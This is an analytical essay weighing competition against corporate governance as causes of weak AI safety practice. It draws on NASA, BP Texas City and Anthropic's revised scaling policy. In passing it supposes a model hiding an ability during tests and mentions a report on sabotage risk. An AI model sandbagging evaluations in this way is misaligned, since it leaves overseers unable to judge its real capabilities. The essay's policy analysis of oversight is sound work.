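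Engineers saw the strike on film the day after Columbia's launch and wanted pictures of the wing from military cameras. The board counted three separate requests, none of which led to pictures. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email warning of grave hazards but never sent it, later explaining that he did not want to jump the chain of command. The usual rule was to prove that the shuttle was safe, but managers expected the engineers to prove that it was in danger, and the engineers needed the pictures to do that. The board thought that an attempt to rescue the crew with another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had understood the damage early enough.

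The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave NASA's culture and organisation as much weight in causing the accident as the foam that struck the shuttle's wing. It described barriers that kept safety information from reaching the right people and "stifled professional differences of opinion". It also found that the safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its money. The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded from outside the programme, to control technical requirements and any exceptions to them.

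NASA was still under pressure. Before the Challenger accident, it planned to reach 24 flights a year, but it flew only nine in 1985. Before the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA had committed to launching a section of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to the date. The board concluded that this schedule had begun to influence decisions, including how managers dealt with the foam strike of October 2002.

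This is production pressure, meaning pressure inside an organisation to meet schedules or cost targets, whether or not a rival causes it. At NASA, it came largely from Congress, the White House and the agency's own promises.

Challenger is the weaker example of the two, because in 1986 the shuttle still competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch commercial satellites. The presidential commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their minds about launching partly to accommodate a major customer. By 2003 the shuttle had almost no commercial competition. Columbia therefore shows that an organisation can ignore its own engineers without a market rival, but it doesn't show that one would do so without a deadline. NASA is also only one organisation, and people study it because it lost two shuttles.

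### Who can stop a release now

AI developers differ a good deal in who could halt a model over the objections of the chief executive. Leaving governments aside, the position at the five largest American developers is roughly this:

| Developer | Who normally decides on a release | Special body that could intervene | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes all directors |
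| Anthropic | Management | Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of seven directors | The seven co-founders, with 50.1% on most matters |
| Google DeepMind | Executives at Google DeepMind and Google | None | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | Management under Mark Zuckerberg | None | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Management under Elon Musk | None | Musk, through SpaceX |

OpenAI has the clearest formal authority to stop a release. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how it works. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. Under an October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.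 The foundation has a 26% stake in the business.

It is harder to judge whether the committee would ever do so. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the commercial company it controls. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks that for people in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors are more detached from the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, attends the commercial board as an observer without a vote. OpenAI also filed confidential paperwork in June 2026 as a first step towards selling shares to the public, but had not decided on timing, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*.

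Anthropic, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026, has a more complicated governance structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special classes of stock, neither of which has economic value. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

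The trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and do not share in its profits, so they meet the requirement of financial independence better than almost anyone else in the industry. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, and the trust has only indirect power over a release. To stop one, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule management. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to leave such decisions to the board.

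The trust may have more direct powers that outsiders can't assess. According to a Wall Street Journal report, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), it can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), points out that in October 2026, before the listing, the trust had filled only three of its four board seats. If the trust's three directors had voted to delay a model and the other three had voted against, the chief executive would have broken the tie. The trust could appoint a majority of the board, but its directors could not have outvoted management without the vote of at least one other director.

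The founders' control has limits too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of them cannot agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. The special share lapses if the number of founders remaining stays below three for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

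Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. If he is right, the people who gain most from the company's growth can remove its main independent check. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Its four current members are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

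The other three developers have nothing comparable. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, where Page and Brin held just over half of the votes in 2025. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. At Meta, Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive and held about 61% of the votes in 2025. Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts and accounts and has no power over AI models. xAI started as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status in 2024. It now belongs to SpaceX, which Musk runs and controls. SpaceX began marketing a share offering in June 2026.

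All three have internal safety reviews, and their ordinary directors could in principle step in. But at Meta and SpaceX the directors would be opposing a chief executive who can outvote all the other shareholders, so safety ultimately depends on the chief executive's judgement.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers with a special body that could intervene, got the Future of Life Institute's best grades for governance and accountability, though OpenAI was only just ahead of Google DeepMind. This only weakly supports the governance explanation, because the graders may have given credit just for having such a body. Neither body has publicly stopped a major release against a chief executive's wishes. That could be because they are too weak, because management consults them early, or because they have agreed with every decision so far.

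### The objection from "amoral drift"

Defenders of the competition explanation can accept nearly all of this and still deny that governance is the underlying cause. Companies need money, computing power and scarce engineers, and these may go to whichever company promises the fastest growth. A developer with a powerful safety board would then raise less money, have more trouble hiring and fall behind. The developers left at the frontier would be those whose governance favours speed, so weak governance would itself be a result of competition.

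The best-developed account of such a process is *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review. It takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments over time. In their model, a bidder offers a high price for a "clean" company, planning to make more money by running it in a "dirty" way. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but feels little responsibility, because one person's shares will hardly affect the outcome, and so sells. Directors who want to keep control expect this and adopt the dirty strategy before a bidder can, even though most of the shareholders would have preferred the company to stay clean.

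Hart and Zingales suggest protecting the company by taking power away from ordinary shareholders, such as through shares with unequal votes or a board like that of a charitable foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something similar, but the Harvard chapter argues that they were guarding against the wrong people. Young companies rarely have enough cash to pay top engineers or buy vast amounts of computing power, so they pay partly in equity. These employees and suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders", then want profit as much as any investor does, and they can do far more damage by leaving.

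The chapter's main example is OpenAI. Investors valued the company at $80 billion in early 2024, up from $29 billion a year earlier, and employees could sell some of their shares at the new price. Microsoft was an investor, a business partner and the supplier of OpenAI's computing power. Altman said in 2023 that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse the company's work. On this reading, the directors who removed him had full legal authority but could not keep the company running against the wishes of its staff and its main supplier. The chapter describes this reading as partly speculative. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety, had led to the dismissal, so the episode is better evidence of the board's power than of how it would handle a dangerous model.

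Much of this argument does not depend on rivals. Employees of a monopoly would also want their shares to rise, and could also resent a board that delayed a profitable product. Competition makes the problem worse because it lets scarce engineers demand more equity and gives them other places to work, as when Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff in 2023. But a board that cannot resist its own employees is also a failure of governance. Amoral drift is better understood as competition and weak governance working together than as evidence for competition alone.

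The claim that investors weed out cautious structures has also become harder to defend since the chapter appeared. Anthropic has raised about $141 billion by Mowshowitz's count, even though a trust elects most of its board. It warns buyers of its public shares that they generally won't be able to affect the outcome of any vote. Two Harvard legal scholars, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, think investors have too little power at OpenAI and Anthropic. Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of ‘self-appointed mission guardians’* (2026) reports their objection that investors provide the capital but have no final say over how management balances profit and mission.

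Investors may have accepted the trust because they expect it never to cost them much. If so, the trust will be tested when it blocks something profitable. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the listing as a new source of pressure to deliver profits. That pressure could come through the share price, which matters to the founders and to every employee who owns stock. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but on the share counts that Lichtenberg reports, the remaining 20% would be worth nearly $3 billion if the company were worth $1 trillion. Pressure is unlikely to come through shareholder votes or a hostile takeover, since the founders and the trust can defeat both.

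Meta's case also weakens the objection. Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders and has a large, profitable advertising business to pay for AI research, so he has more freedom than most chief executives to choose a slower pace or a stronger safety board. Rivals could still hire away his engineers or attract his customers. But he has not created an independent check on his decisions about AI models, and investors cannot have forced him to go without one.

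NASA offers something close to a before-and-after comparison. A few months after the Challenger accident, President Reagan took the shuttle out of the commercial satellite business, which removed most of its market competition. NASA also reorganised its safety staff. If competition had been the main reason for NASA's poor governance, engineers should have found it easier to get managers to listen once most of that competition was gone. But seventeen years after Challenger, engineers who were worried about damage to Columbia's wing could not get managers to have it photographed.

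## How to tell the two causes apart, and how they combine

When a developer skips a safety test, outsiders usually can't tell whether it feared a rival or ignored its own staff. But competition and poor internal governance should differ in which precautions they weaken, at which companies, and when.

| Question | If competition is the cause | If the company's governance is the cause |
|---|---|---|
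| Was the missing precaution cheap and quick? | Companies drop slow, expensive precautions and keep cheap ones | Cheap precautions go missing too |
| Do companies with the same rivals behave differently? | They behave much alike | They differ according to who holds power inside each company |
| Does practice improve when a company's lead grows? | Yes, because it can afford to wait | Little changes |
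| Does the same failure occur without rivals? | Rarely | Often |
| Did the people who decided know of the risk? | Yes, and they took it reluctantly | Often not, or they knew and gained from ignoring it |

Every one of these questions can mislead. A well-documented industrial accident shows how.

### Cheap precautions and known risks at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which flowed into a drum that vented straight into the open air. An idling pickup truck ignited the vapour, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

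The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007), which investigates such accidents, found that some of the missing precautions were expensive. BP could have replaced the drum with a flare system, which burns escaping vapour safely, but cost discouraged refinery officials from doing so. Other precautions were cheap, such as clearing the work trailers before the restart. All 15 victims were in or near these trailers, some of them as close as 121 feet (37 metres) to the drum. The refinery also never provided the second control-room operator that a 2003 review had recommended for restarts. A badly calibrated gauge showed the liquid falling while it was rising to 158 feet (48 metres). Supervisors knew that the gauge had problems but signed off the equipment checks anyway.

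Competition is a poor explanation for missing precautions that would cause little delay. In Gan's model, three racing companies accept a month's delay only if it removes at least about 8.3% of the danger. For a one-day check, the equivalent threshold is about 0.3%. If a developer skips a one-day check that would remove much more than that, competition probably isn't the only cause.

However, pressure can also crowd out precautions that take little money or effort. BP ordered a 25% cut in its refineries' fixed costs in 1999, and Texas City then reduced the number of control-room operators for that area from two to one. By the day of the explosion, operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. A race could have the same effect at an AI developer. If everyone is working towards a launch date, nobody may have time for a check that takes an afternoon. The absence of such a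 precaution is therefore better evidence of poor governance if somebody was responsible for taking it and had the time to do so.

How much the cuts mattered is also disputed. A BP spokesman quoted in EHS Today's *CSB* pointed out that BP's own investigation had not named budget decisions as a root cause. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up under former secretary of state James Baker, could not determine whether the company had ever deliberately withheld money from safety.

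In one sense, BP's leaders clearly knew of the danger at Texas City. From 2002, executives in London received a series of audits that found serious safety problems there. The refinery's safety plan for 2005 even listed as a key risk that "Texas City kills someone in the next 12-18 months". But BP's leaders were also watching injury rates, which were improving. Those rates mostly reflect slips, falls and vehicle accidents, and the Baker panel found that BP mistook them for a sign that it had the risk of fires and explosions under control.

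An AI company's executives could be in the same position. They might have read a memo about a dangerous ability and still feel reassured by a good score on a test that measures something else. We would then have to ask what they knew and which numbers they relied on, because asking only whether they "knew" is too crude.

Whether executives knew about a risk doesn't by itself show which cause was at work. An executive who releases a model despite a known risk may be trapped by competition or may simply have a bonus that depends on the release date. If executives didn't know, the cause is still unclear, because a company in a hurry has a reason not to look for risks. It helps to look at what executives do once they know. Those who feel trapped by competition should welcome a rule that slows every company equally, though they might still oppose a particular rule because they think it is badly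 designed or wouldn't bind foreign rivals.

### Companies that face the same rivals

BP's five American refineries had the same owner and corporate safety policy and sold the same product, but the Baker panel found a distinct safety culture at each. Workers at Cherry Point, in Washington State, had a very open and trusting relationship with management, which BP had not established at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. Local management evidently made a difference, since all the refineries shared an oil market and a head office.

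Differences between oil companies look even larger. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit news organisation, counted the safety violations that federal inspectors classed as wilful at American refineries between June 2007 and February 2010. BP had 829 of the 851. Inspectors had good reason to look hard at BP after the explosion, so the count probably exaggerates how much worse BP was than other refiners. Still, BP's problems lasted for years after they were known. When the U.S. Department of Labor checked whether BP had kept the promises it made after the accident, it issued 270 notices for hazards that the company had failed to correct in four years, and found 439 new wilful violations at Texas City alone.

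The same comparison favours the governance explanation among AI developers, where the Future of Life Institute's grades run from C+ to F. But these companies face the same rivals from different positions. A company that is behind may have more reason than the leader to take risks, and one that sells to banks may need a better safety record than one that sells to hobbyists. These differences in market position, rather than differences in governance, could explain some of the spread in grades.

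Comparing companies can explain why one has worse safety practices than another, but not why all of them are worse than they should be. If competition lowered every developer's safety grade by a full grade, the gaps between them would stay the same. The Baker panel found serious problems at all five BP refineries, including the good ones, and did not believe such problems were limited to BP. Measuring an effect common to every company requires cases where the amount of competition varies.

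### What happens when the number of rivals changes

Car inspections provide an unusually clear case. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million emissions tests from 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Most of the facilities were private garages, dealers and petrol stations. The state fixes the price of a test, so they cannot compete on price, but they can compete by passing cars that ought to fail. They have an incentive to pass these cars because drivers whose car failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year.

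Bennett and colleagues counted the other facilities within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, of each one. Each extra neighbour was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate, or 0.09 points after they allowed for the car's make, model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars fail, so by their calculation one more rival means that a facility passes about one in every hundred cars that should fail.

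Dense areas might differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the study looked for facilities where competition should have no effect. Some 442 facilities test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or a utility's vans, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby facilities. The effect of competition appeared in cars from before model year 2001, whose tests are easier to cheat, but almost disappeared in newer ones. Facilities that had opened within the past year, and badly needed customers, responded much more strongly to competition than established ones.

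This is good evidence that competition can weaken a safety check. The police garages are close to an ideal comparison because they run the same test under the same law but have no rivals. But the result depends on what customers want. A driver with a polluting car wants a lenient test and can tell when he gets one. Buyers of AI want a capable model soon, so they gain from a lax test only if it makes the model arrive earlier or refuse fewer requests.

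Competition may improve behaviour where customers dislike misconduct and can find out about it. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports less misconduct at companies whose products faced a greater threat from rivals. Misconduct also fell in industries that large tariff cuts had suddenly exposed to foreign competition. Companies under competitive pressure spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Companies that misbehaved did worse in the market afterwards, but only if they faced serious competition.

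The two findings are compatible. Competition makes companies give customers more of what they want, and emissions fraud is one of the things customers want. Nobody has yet measured either effect at frontier AI developers.

Outsiders could also watch what a developer does when its lead changes. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, doubling the leader's advantage doubles its safety level, until it reaches complete safety. A developer that tested for longer when it was ahead and cut testing when a rival caught up would fit that pattern. This would also suggest that its managers wanted to be careful, since a badly governed company might spend the extra time on its next product.

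But a lead is hard to interpret. The company may not know it has one, because rivals keep their best models private, or it may expect the lead to disappear within weeks. It may also be ahead because it skipped tests earlier, in which case being ahead would not explain why it looks careless. When Anthropic held back Mythos, it had both an advanced model and better governance grades than its rivals, so the decision fits either explanation.

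### Pressure that does not come from a rival

If the same failure occurs in an organisation without rivals, competition isn't necessary to cause it. NASA's loss of Columbia is one example, and nuclear power companies with local monopolies may provide others. Competition could still do harm where it exists, and organisations without rivals still have budgets and deadlines. Studies of workplace injuries give some idea of how much these pressures matter.

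*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) linked 43,721 annual injury records from American workplaces, covering 2002 to 2009, to the finances of the 2,251 companies that owned them. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22% of its assets, injuries the next year were 5.6% higher relative to the average rate. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work were 6.5% higher.

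Debt might not be the cause. Badly run companies could both borrow too much and hurt more workers, which would make this a governance effect in disguise. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash companies had for reasons unrelated to safety:

- A 2004 tax break let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- The 2007–08 financial crisis hit companies that had a lot of debt falling due.
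- Swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses.

In all three cases, more cash went with fewer injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would lower a company's injury rate by 8.4% to 11.9%. The individual experiments have weaknesses. The oil comparison covers only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies, and the companies hit hard by the crisis already differed from the others before it. But the three events were unrelated, so finding the same pattern in all of them is more convincing than any single result. Cohn and Wardlaw also cite studies that found fewer serious accidents at more profitable airlines.

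Their explanation is that spending on safety pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure, so it is easy to cut. That applies to AI developers too, although the leading ones have had little trouble raising money and are more likely to be short of time and chips.

Safety can also get worse in a boom. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) found that injuries and breaches of safety rules at American metal mines increased substantially when metal prices rose, but that injuries fell when a shock raised only a mine's cash flow. This is probably because an hour spent on safety costs more when the ore is worth more. This pressure doesn't require a race, since a mine that sells at the world price doesn't have to beat other mines. Even an AI monopolist would find a month's delay expensive while demand for its product was booming.

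Investors are another source of pressure. The Pump Handle, a public health blog, describes a study by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel that compared companies' injury rates with how well they did against analysts' profit forecasts. Companies that barely met or slightly beat the forecasts had more injuries than those that beat them comfortably or missed them completely. This suggests that managers close to a target pushed staff harder or cut safety spending to reach it. A rival might make the target harder to hit, but the managers are responding to the target. Pressure to meet a release date is therefore weak evidence of a race unless the date can be traced to a rival.

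### How pressure moves a company towards an accident

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) combines these pressures in one model, in which an organisation works within three boundaries. If it crosses the first, it goes bankrupt. If it crosses the second, its staff have more work than they will accept, and if it crosses the third, it has an accident.

People constantly try small variations in how they work. Management rewards those that save money, and staff prefer those that save effort. Both pressures push the organisation away from bankruptcy and overwork and towards the boundary where accidents happen, even if nobody decides to be unsafe. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while someone keeps them up.

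Backup protections make the movement hard to see. If a plant has several defences against the same accident, dropping one has no visible effect, and whoever drops it may be relying on others that colleagues have already weakened. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, cargo, passengers and schedules each made choices that seemed sensible to them, and nobody saw how those choices combined. At an AI developer, one team might shorten its tests because another monitors the model after release, while the monitoring team assumes that thorough testing has already caught the worst problems.

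Rasmussen blames an "aggressive, competitive environment" for the drift, but his model works with any pressure to save money or effort. Competition increases that pressure, and weak governance removes what counters it. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which has happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company starts 100 steps from the accident boundary. Each month, pressure moves it three steps closer and its safety staff move it three steps back, so it stays where it is.

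- If a new rival raises the pressure to five steps, the company reaches the boundary in 50 months.
- If there is no new rival but the safety staff lose influence and can push back only one step, it also takes 50 months.
- If both happen, it takes 25.

In the first two cases, an investigator would find the same slow loss of precautions and the same accident. To tell them apart, the investigator would need records from those years of what safety staff asked for and how managers responded.

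Rasmussen's model is a diagram and an argument, without measured quantities, and it can be made to fit almost any accident afterwards. It is most useful as a warning that an investigator who asks only why the last precaution failed may miss the years of drift that left everything depending on it. Rasmussen thought that if one trigger had been removed, another would very likely have set off the accident later.

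### Why the blame cannot simply be divided

When two causes act together, asking what percentage of the harm each is responsible for may have no single answer. Suppose these are the chances that a developer releases a model that does serious harm:

| | Good governance | Weak governance |
|---|---|---|
| **No competition** | 5% | 15% |
| **Competition** | 10% | 40% |

In an example with invented numbers, a company with both problems has a 40% risk and a company with neither has a 5% risk. Removing competition would lower the first company's risk to 15%, a reduction of 25 percentage points. Fixing its governance instead would lower the risk to 10%, a reduction of 30 points. These reductions add up to 55 points, but doing both would lower the risk by only 35.

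They overlap because 20 of the 35 points appear only when both problems are present, and fixing either problem removes them. If competition is removed first, it accounts for 25 points and governance for the remaining 10. If governance is fixed first, it accounts for 30 and competition for 5. Both calculations are correct. Averaging the two orders gives 15 points to competition and 20 to governance, but neither average is the effect that action by a government or a board would have.

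The combination may be so bad because competition produces more proposals to release a model early, and weak governance lets more bad proposals through. In the table, competition alone doubles the risk and weak governance alone triples it. If these effects multiplied, a company with both problems would have a 30% risk. A 40% risk requires one problem to make the other worse, as would happen if a company in a race also took power away from its safety staff because they were slowing it down.

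The two causes could also overlap, so that either one alone produces most of the risk. Suppose the risk is 5% with neither problem, 30% with either one alone, and 40% with both. Fixing one problem then lowers the risk by only 10 percentage points, while fixing both lowers it by 35. A government that tried one remedy and saw little improvement might wrongly conclude that the cause it addressed was unimportant.

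Research described by CLS Blue Sky Blog found that competition and good governance act as substitutes in reducing misconduct, so competition reduces it most at companies whose own controls are weak. If that held for AI, a badly governed developer would be safer with competition than without it, and the 40% in the table should be below 15%. That seems unlikely for dangers that customers cannot see, but the finding is a reason not to assume that the two problems always multiply each other's effects.

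No one can fill in the whole table using real developers. All of them have rivals, so researchers can only guess at the top row, for developers without rivals, from organisations that do very different work. The bottom row is uncertain too, because companies choose their own governance. Founders who set up a strong safety board may also care more about safety, and might have been more careful than others even without the board.

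### When nobody knows how to make a model safe

Both explanations assume that the company had a safer option and failed to take it. But practice may sometimes be weak because safety science is too immature to offer one. For example, a developer with no rivals and excellent governance could still release a dangerous model if it had no reliable way to tell whether the model was hiding an ability during tests.

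If missing knowledge were the main cause, companies should all be weak in the same places and improve together as research advances. The grades for existential safety, all D+ or worse, fit this fairly well, and perhaps nobody knows how to earn a B.

Missing knowledge explains the rest of the record less well. The median company could triple its score in SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks by copying practices that at least one developer has already written down. It would still miss 46% of the marks. Missing knowledge is a more plausible explanation for those, although some are for methods that older industries have used for decades.

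Competition can also explain why the knowledge is missing. Trout points out that safety research has large upfront costs and that much of the benefit goes to rivals, who can use the results without paying for them. Each company therefore does less of it than would be best for the industry as a whole. Companies also have too little incentive to protect the industry's reputation, because a disaster on the scale of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage every AI developer, and the one that caused it would bear only part of the loss.

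Uncertainty becomes more dangerous as the number of developers grows, even if none of them is racing. Trout mentions the "unilateralist curse", in which the most optimistic of several parties decides for all of them because each can take a risky step alone. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a certain kind of dangerous model to be safe. With five developers judging independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 41%. Trout adds that overconfidence is common in young industries with many venture-backed startups.

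Poor governance can keep a company ignorant too. Before the explosion at the Texas City refinery, the same drum had released flammable vapour at least eight times, and the company had investigated only three of those releases. Rasmussen thought the most promising way to manage risk was to find the boundary of safe operation and make it visible to the people working near it, which a company can't do if it doesn't study its near misses.

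A developer that cannot measure a danger can still wait, limit who gets the model, or keep it away from systems where it could do the most damage. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't by itself explain a decision to go ahead anyway. Competition and governance failures are the obvious candidates.

One way to check whether the knowledge was missing is to have capable outsiders test the same model. If they find a serious fault within days by ordinary methods, the developer could have found it too. If they have as much time and access as the company's staff and find nothing, but a serious fault appears after release, it is more likely that the knowledge was missing.

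## Safety promises and testing time under competition

Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for weakening its safety framework in February 2026. Companies rarely explain such changes this openly, which makes this the best-documented case supporting the view that competition weakens safety practice.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI developer. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, each stricter than the one below. If a model reached a new capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until they were. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept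 the risk acceptable.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by two GovAI researchers, Williams and Freund, points out that the promise always had an exception. In a footnote to the 2023 version, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much easier to invoke. Anthropic could now weaken its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. It would then have to put serious effort into persuading the US government to act.

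The first kind of emergency might never happen, but rivals with weaker safeguards are common. So by late 2024 the promise to pause already depended largely on how competitors behaved, though few readers of the policy seem to have noticed.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It drops the implied promise to pause. Reaching Level 4 on a security scale devised by RAND, a research organisation, which would protect a model's weights from theft by hostile states, was previously a promise and is now only a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

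Anthropic explains the change in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem. The company argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others carried on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

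This is the race argument in a company's own words, but it is a forecast. Anthropic acknowledges in the same passage that the situation, in which a rival overtakes it during a pause, "has not yet arisen". In the announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) also reports that it introduced its Level 3 safeguards on its own in May 2025, at a reasonable cost. Competition had not yet stopped Anthropic from keeping its promises, but the company expected the later ones to be much more expensive.

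The announcement also gives reasons that have little to do with rivals. One is that Anthropic could not tell how much biological risk its models posed. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. A monopolist would have the same trouble interpreting the tests, though it might find it easier to wait for the trial.

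Some of the promised safeguards may also be impossible for any company to achieve. RAND's highest security level is meant to stop attacks by the most capable states, and RAND considers it "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by this stage, but it says the US government shifted its focus to competitiveness and economic growth instead.

Williams and Freund describe another problem with the old policy. Reaching a higher threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. This is a weakness in governance as much as an effect of competition, because Anthropic made that judgment itself when it could have kept the promise and let someone else judge.

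On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it liked. Two weeks later, Version 3.0 dropped full automation of that work as a threshold and kept only a higher one. Crossing the lower threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had reduced the risk of misalignment to an acceptable level. Writing such a case takes far less time than a pause, so competition is a poor explanation for dropping the requirement. Anthropic had at least published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and its new Risk Reports cover some of the same ground.

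### Precautions that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Those commitments are unchanged in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2.

| Scenario | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | No competitor will soon develop a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
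| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

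Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models. Under version 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also qualifies if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI's help.

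The first promise applies only if Anthropic is clearly ahead, and the second only if all its competitors are careful. Neither therefore covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation the collective action argument describes. Even if all the competitors were careful, Anthropic would have trouble establishing it. If it were 90% sure about each of four competitors, and the four judgements were independent, it would be only 66% sure about all of them. Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to determine whether a scenario applies.

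Demanding strong evidence can still be reasonable. In the earlier stag hunt, being careful was the better choice if the rival was more than 50% likely to be careful too. If the payoff for being careful alone were −5 instead of 0, because a company that paused alone might never catch up, the rival would have to be more than 86% likely to be careful. Anthropic's conditions make sense for a company that thinks it is in a game like this, but they would do little to get cooperation started.

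The rewrite also changed what Anthropic does when it doesn't know how careful its rivals are. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if it found that competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and raises them if it finds that competitors have strong ones or that it has a clear lead. With perfect information, the two approaches might often lead to the same decision. But developers keep their unreleased models secret, so the starting point, which is now less cautious, will decide many cases.

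In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in cases the appendix does not cover. In version 3.4, the company goes slightly further and says it "would strongly consider" doing so.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund report that some people who had trusted Anthropic felt misled. They complained that the company had let its promise to pause look more binding than it was and had not corrected the impression. The exception for careless rivals is only a partial defence. To use it, Anthropic would have had to show that a particular competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and then make its case to the US government. Rewriting the policy required only a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, and approval from the board after it consulted the Long-Term Benefit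 Trust.

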